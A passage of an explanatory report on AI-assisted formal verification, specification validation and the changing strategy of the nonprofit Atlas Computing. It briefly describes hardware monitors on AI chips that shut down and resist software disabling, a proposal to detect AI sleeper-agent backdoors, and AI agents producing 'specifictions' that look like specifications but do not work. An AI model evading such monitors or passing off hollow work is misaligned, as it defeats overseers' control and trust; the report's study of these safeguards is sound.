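The premise about patches was tested in October 2026, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

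So the delay before a patch arrives is dangerous, and defenders gave something up to avoid it. But the episode is also evidence against the idea that flaw-finding AI mainly helps attackers, because the people who found the flaws reported them. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor attack or defense. The National Academies expect restrictions on the strongest models to slow the spread of attack capabilities but not stop it permanently. That makes software that can withstand such models more valuable, and their report includes formal verification among several defenses.

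Verification tools can also find flaws, which complicates Miyazono's argument. When a proof fails, the tool that Philipp used often gives a counterexample, an input for which the code breaks its specification. A maintainer can use the counterexample to fix the bug, but an attacker can run the same tool on any open-source program. Theorem published a bug-finding technique in October 2025, as its research page shows. Atlas's answer works best for replacement software, which an AI can write and prove correct without anyone looking for bugs in the old version.

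People then have to install the replacement, and they may do that as slowly as they install patches, but one replacement can remove a class of flaws that would otherwise need many patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this will reach most companies soon: they rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to deploy updates quickly. Even capable organizations may not switch. miTLS, a verified library for secure connections, was developed over ten years but saw little use, partly because applications written for OpenSSL would have needed rewriting.

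### What a software proof leaves open

Much of that old software would be difficult to verify. Banks and governments still depend on COBOL, a language from the 1950s with many incompatible versions. Proving anything about a COBOL program requires a mathematical definition of the language, and a 1990s attempt covered only about 40% of it.

Proofs about source code also depend on the compiler and the hardware. Philipp's agents proved properties of source code, which an unverified compiler then turned into machine instructions. Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler, but they still assume that the processor behaves as described. Symbolic Software (2026) recounts a failure in libcrux, a cryptography library whose developers promote it as high-assurance and formally verified. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that one of its components generated different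 keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer.

Timing, which the seL4 proofs also leave out, is one side channel through which a program can leak secrets even when its answers are correct. Philipp had the agents run timing tests on some of the cryptography, but those tests can miss leaks that they don't trigger. Attackers can also get in by deceiving people. If an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, a system that provably admits only users with the right credentials will admit the attacker.

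Cryptographic proofs usually rely on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. In a *Joint statement* on advances in cryptography on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. If someone breaks an algorithm, a proof that a program implements it correctly remains valid, but the program no longer keeps its users' data secret.

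Both companies now plan to switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. AI could make the replacement code cheaper to write and verify, but Philipp's results show that much would still need to be proved. His agents proved that their post-quantum programs had no run-time errors, but relied on tests to check that the programs computed the right function.

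## What has Atlas Computing built, and why did its strategy change?

Atlas Computing has put most of its technical effort into specifications, where AI has made less progress than on proofs. Working with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit, it first wrote a roadmap of AI tools for formal verification. Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work, and Miyazono shared the roadmap with supporters in July 2024.

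In a talk that May, *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Lin gave simple demonstrations of what language models could already do without special training. Lin preferred "correct-by-construction" programming to having a model write code one token at a time. The former derives a program from its specification in steps that each preserve correctness. In *Safety by Shared Synthesis*, Lin (2024) added that people should construct specifications, programs and proofs collaboratively. However, the AI agents that did so well in 2026 mostly generated first and checked afterwards.

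In *Q4 kickoff update*, Miyazono (2024) announced Atlas's first prototype, InterAgent, to test whether software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with AI's help. The team planned to start with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into languages such as Lean, where a developer can state what the program should do.

A grant from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences turned this into a larger project, the Specification IDE. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an application for writing code. Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham* describes the project as an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating formal specifications for computer code. Atlas's public accounts (Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*) record $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences since February 2025. The first task was to formalize natural-language descriptions of cryptography, and Miyazono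 hoped to try other kinds of policy later. Cryptography was a sensible start because its standards are unusually precise, but success there would not show that the tool could handle vaguer requirements.

Atlas wrote monthly progress notes for Schmidt Sciences. Its next three updates to supporters, from August 2025 to February 2026, don't mention the Specification IDE, so they don't show whether it helped developers write better specifications.

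### How to check what a specification means

Suppose a cryptographic standard forbids using the same nonce twice with the same key. (A nonce is a number that should be used only once, and repeating one can expose the messages it protects.) An AI formalizes this as "no two messages in a session have the same nonce". A program that keeps its key but restarts its nonces at zero in every session satisfies the formal rule and breaks the real one. There are several ways a cryptographer might discover this:

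- **Look at behaviors.** A tool displays things the specification allows, such as two sessions that both use nonce 0 with one key. The cryptographer sees at once that this is wrong, provided that the tool picks that case out of the huge number available.
- **Test examples.** The cryptographer writes down some acceptable and unacceptable behaviors, and the tool checks that the specification agrees. This works if somebody thinks of an example with two sessions.
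- **Translate it back.** A second AI, which has not seen the standard, puts the formal rule into English. The words "in a session" may give the mistake away, but an AI that writes "nonces never repeat" will hide it.
- **Compare variants.** The tool formalizes the standard twice and searches for a behavior that one version allows and the other forbids. If both versions contain the same misunderstanding, it finds nothing.

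The first and last of these match the edge-case and comparison tools on Atlas's early wish list. The updates do not report which methods the Specification IDE used. In *The Intelligence Curse w/ Evan Miyazono*, a spring 2026 interview on The Blockchain Socialist podcast, Miyazono described a future tool that would explain how a formalization differs from a variant and when the difference would matter.

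Researchers elsewhere have published clearer results on using examples to test specifications. In a technique from Nik Swamy and Shuvendu Lahiri, a verifier tries to prove the answer to a small test using only the specification. For example, if the specification of a sorting function is strong enough, the verifier can prove that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey found this too expensive in Lean, where a budget that would cover dozens of such tests in Dafny barely covered three or four.

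Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, therefore replaces the proof with three weaker checks. A specification has a precondition, *pre*, which says what inputs it covers, and a postcondition, *post*, which says what outputs are acceptable. For an input *i* with intended output *o*, the checks are:

- Admissibility: *pre*(*i*) is true, so the specification covers this input.
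- Soundness: *post*(*i*, *o*) is true, so it accepts the right answer.
- Uniqueness: *post*(*i*, *o*′) is false for every *o*′ ≠ *o*, so it rejects all the wrong ones.

There are usually infinitely many wrong answers, so a program generates random ones and checks whether any satisfy the specification. If even one does, the specification is too weak, but finding none is only evidence that it isn't. Sergey used this method to find that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code generation were too weak.

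One of Sergey's examples is a sorting specification of the kind a language model might write. Random testing quickly shows that it accepts a list containing 0 when the input is empty. In Sergey's paraphrase, the output must be in order and contain every element of the input. But the formal version starts checking at position 1, and Lean counts positions from 0, so it ignores the first element. Given 3, 1, 2, it would accept 1, 2. This is probably a slip in the post, and the uniqueness check could catch it, but nobody would notice it from the English paraphrase.

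The uniqueness check assumes that each input has one right answer, but a route planner may find two equally short routes. The check also doesn't suit confidentiality well, which depends on what someone can learn by comparing several runs of a program. Someone also has to supply correct examples. Even then the result can be too weak, as it often was for Bakšys and colleagues, who had test cases for every task.

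Experts who met at the German research center Dagstuhl in September 2025 couldn't agree on what counts as a specification. In their report, *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave people and AI agents the same task, designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents that looked like specifications but didn't work as specifications. The report calls these "specifictions". The agents often committed to details too early and let the meanings of terms drift. Castillo-Effen concluded that people cannot yet leave this work to autonomous agents. The results were preliminary, and the agents have since improved at other tasks, so his conclusion may already be out of date.

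Another talk at the seminar reported discouraging results for showing people behaviors. Alcino Cunha and colleagues ran a large study of students learning the specification language Alloy, whose tools draw a picture of a case that an incorrect specification mishandles. Pointing to the exact location of the error was the only hint that improved students' immediate performance, and no hint, including the pictures, improved what they remembered. A cryptographer judging two sessions with the same nonce has an easier task than a student repairing a formula, but the study suggests that a tool should show which clause is at fault as well as what goes wrong.

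According to the Foresight Institute's page for one of his talks, Miyazono has asked whether a tool could group a program's accessible states into clusters that people could label as intended or unintended with a high, adjustable level of confidence. The accessible states are all the combinations of values that the program's variables can reach. Someone could then judge a few hundred clusters instead of billions of states. But harmful states can look almost the same as harmless ones. Two states of a login system might differ only in whether the password was correct, and a clustering method that gives that variable no extra weight would put them together. Attackers also look for the rare states that a statistical guarantee is most likely to miss. Clusters might still be a good way to choose which behaviors to show people.

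### The goals of 2024 and what came of them

In February 2024, Miyazono told supporters that Atlas already had allies of AI-assisted verification at several US agencies and companies, and that the main limit seemed to be a shortage of talent. He listed four top goals for the year:

| Goal for 2024 | What the updates report, July 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hold a 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties | A summit of about 40 experts in spring 2025, and the FMxAI conference that fall |
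| Persuade at least one official to expand training in AI and formal verification | No such commitment |
| Persuade NIST, the US standards agency, to treat provable safety as an important approach | Windham's participation in a NIST event in July 2024, but no change at the agency |
| Find money and a leader for the toxicity competition | No mention of it |

Atlas did best at bringing people together. The Guaranteed Safe AI Summit brought together about 40 guests from research, industry and philanthropy, and Miyazono reported a few small wins and hopes of a large collaboration. Atlas Computing's *Symposium on AI-assisted Formal Specifications at ICSE 2025* describes an event planned for Ottawa on using AI to let engineers and subject experts write and review specifications themselves. Atlas postponed it to organize something bigger and held a symposium on verifying Rust programs instead. The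 page for that event, *Symposium on Formal Methods for RUST at ICSE 2025*, lists 42 attendees.

The bigger event was FMxAI 2025, for people who work on formal methods and machine learning. Miyazono reported that 70% of survey respondents said they would attend again and highly recommend it to colleagues, but he gave no attendance figure. Atlas's accounts include a fund for a second FMxAI event in June 2026.

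### Two projects leave

Atlas's hardware work began in July 2024, when Mehmet Sencan joined for three months to prototype hardware that Miyazono compared to nuclear inspectors for AI chips. By March 2025 the work had become a separate company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Miyazono as a senior adviser. Earendil designs flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are security layers built around AI chips.

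In the podcast, Miyazono described an ambitious version in which each chip would run an approved monitor on everything the AI produced, and would shut itself off if it could not regularly reach a shared ledger maintained by national governments. Opening the device would destroy the chips. Formal verification would show that nobody could turn off the monitor through software. He said this would take a lot of international cooperation, and he wasn't sure there would be any.

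Jason Gross left soon afterwards to start a company, Theorem. Atlas had hired him for the ten months of the Schmidt Sciences grant, but in April 2025 Miyazono announced that Atlas had "spun out Jason Gross early" to pursue much more ambitious work on turning natural language into formal mathematics.

Alexandre Rademaker, a formal methods researcher, and Lin, who had left Topos by then, joined the Specification IDE project part-time. Atlas also agreed with the Beneficial AI Foundation that Atlas would generate specifications and check that they were right, while the foundation would verify that code met them.

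### Starting from the problem

In August 2025, Atlas Computing announced a new strategy of making it easy for specialists to take on the most important neglected problems related to powerful AI. It would list problems, possible solutions and the skills each one needed. It had no preference about whether a solution was a startup, a nonprofit, a government policy or a project inside an AI company.

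Miyazono attributed the change mainly to the scale of the work. He thought formal verification and hardware governance both made more sense as focused research organizations, which he said in the podcast typically cost $10 million to $50 million over three to five years. Atlas's Open Collective account had raised about $2.1 million in total by spring 2026. Miyazono had just become a research fellow at Convergent Research, so much of what he had been doing at Atlas could move there, freeing Atlas to do something else. He also credited Tzu Kit Chan, the new chief of staff, with helping to work out what Atlas did better than others.

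By February 2026 the plan had become more specific. Miyazono wrote that many grantmakers complain that too few organizations have the right skills, connections and approach to solve the most important problems. Atlas would start from a problem, design the solution most likely to work, and then recruit people to carry it out. It called the goal "AI resilience", meaning a society prepared for the risks of powerful AI, and published a list of challenges in areas such as cybersecurity (about 20 challenges), biosecurity and the protection of AI models from theft.

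According to Atlas's home page, starting a new organization takes a mix of skills that no one person is likely to have, but many of those skills are needed only once. Atlas offers to supply them from outside by finding the people affected, drafting milestones, lining up early funders and recruiting an expert to take over. Miyazono places this role between a think tank, which has a good proposal but nobody to carry it out, and an incubator, which waits for a founder to arrive with the right idea.

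Miyazono wanted to hire "field strategists" to do this work across more subjects. They would need to know a field well enough to say confidently that nobody was solving a problem, and be persuasive enough to get a director at a large company to help. One of his examples is software updates that install without a restart, which would shorten the time attackers have to exploit a known flaw. Another is a system of digital signatures that would let an AI, when asked to attack a server as a security test, confirm that the server belongs to the person asking. Neither requires formal verification, and both might help sooner than rewriting the world's software.

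His own writing had broadened too. In August 2025, the think tank Institute for Progress published *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, his proposal for a $250 million US government pilot to find and prevent hidden backdoors in AI models.

The strategy suits Miyazono's record. He says that between his studio at Protocol Labs and Atlas, he has introduced about seven founders to a problem, a possible solution and their first funder. Convergent Research's *Evan Miyazono* credits the studio with launching five organizations, so Theorem and Earendil would bring the total to seven, if he is counting one founder for each. But Atlas's two began when Gross and Sencan, whom Atlas had hired for technical work, left to continue it, not from a published list of problems. Miyazono acknowledges that such people might have been natural founders anyway, though he suspects that many more people could start organizations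 if someone showed them how.

Recruiting was slower than Miyazono had hoped. In November 2025 he wanted a small group of strategists to start in December or January, and in February 2026 he was aiming for later that quarter. In the spring he was still looking for strategists and donors. Atlas's Open Collective account then held about $167,000, against an estimated annual budget of $423,000. Atlas may have had money elsewhere, since it had become an independent nonprofit in 2025.

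### Where the verification work went

Miyazono kept working on specifications through Convergent Research. In the podcast, he said he was raising money for a focused research organization to build tools that help people decide whether a formal statement is the right version of a theorem or a software requirement. The same tools might later apply to computer hardware, contracts or parts of the tax code. He did not expect them to provide certainty, because "you never know you specified the right thing". But he thought the effort was worthwhile because people who put more work into saying what they want need to do less checking of the result.

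Validation is a good choice of problem. AI companies have strong reasons to improve at writing code and proofs, and they already have, while validation has had less attention and its benefits are spread across everyone who uses specifications. But whoever builds validation tools will need to test them on people, because a tool that generates convincing explanations could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

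Atlas also contributed to CSLib, an open-source library of computer science in Lean. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) write in *CSLib* that the library aims to do for computer science what Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, has done for mathematics. It should eventually contain theory, verified code and a system for reasoning about programs. Rademaker is one of the library's two technical leads, but CSLib is not an Atlas project. Its steering committee consists of researchers from Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities. By May 2026, the project's slides (CSLib, 2026) listed Rademaker under the Getulio Vargas Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, and no longer under Atlas.

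A shared library could make specifications easier to get right, because writers could reuse definitions that many people have examined. But a mistake in one of those definitions would spread to everything built on it. In a related project, Rademaker set out to bring s2n-bignum into Lean. s2n-bignum is Amazon's library for the large-number arithmetic used in cryptography, and it already has machine-checked proofs in an older system, HOL Light, as Reservoir's *Bignum-Lean* explains.

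In May 2026 Atlas and Apart Research, an AI safety organization, invited applications for a Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship. Small teams would spend at least eight hours a week on specifications, their validation and their resistance to attack. *Apr May 2026 AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026), a newsletter, reported 14 mentors with projects and a weekend hackathon on the same themes. The fellowship required no particular background and was unpaid by default. Apart Research told prospective mentors that they could use the four-month fellowship to try out people they might hire, which would also help with the talent shortage Miyazono had reported in 2024.
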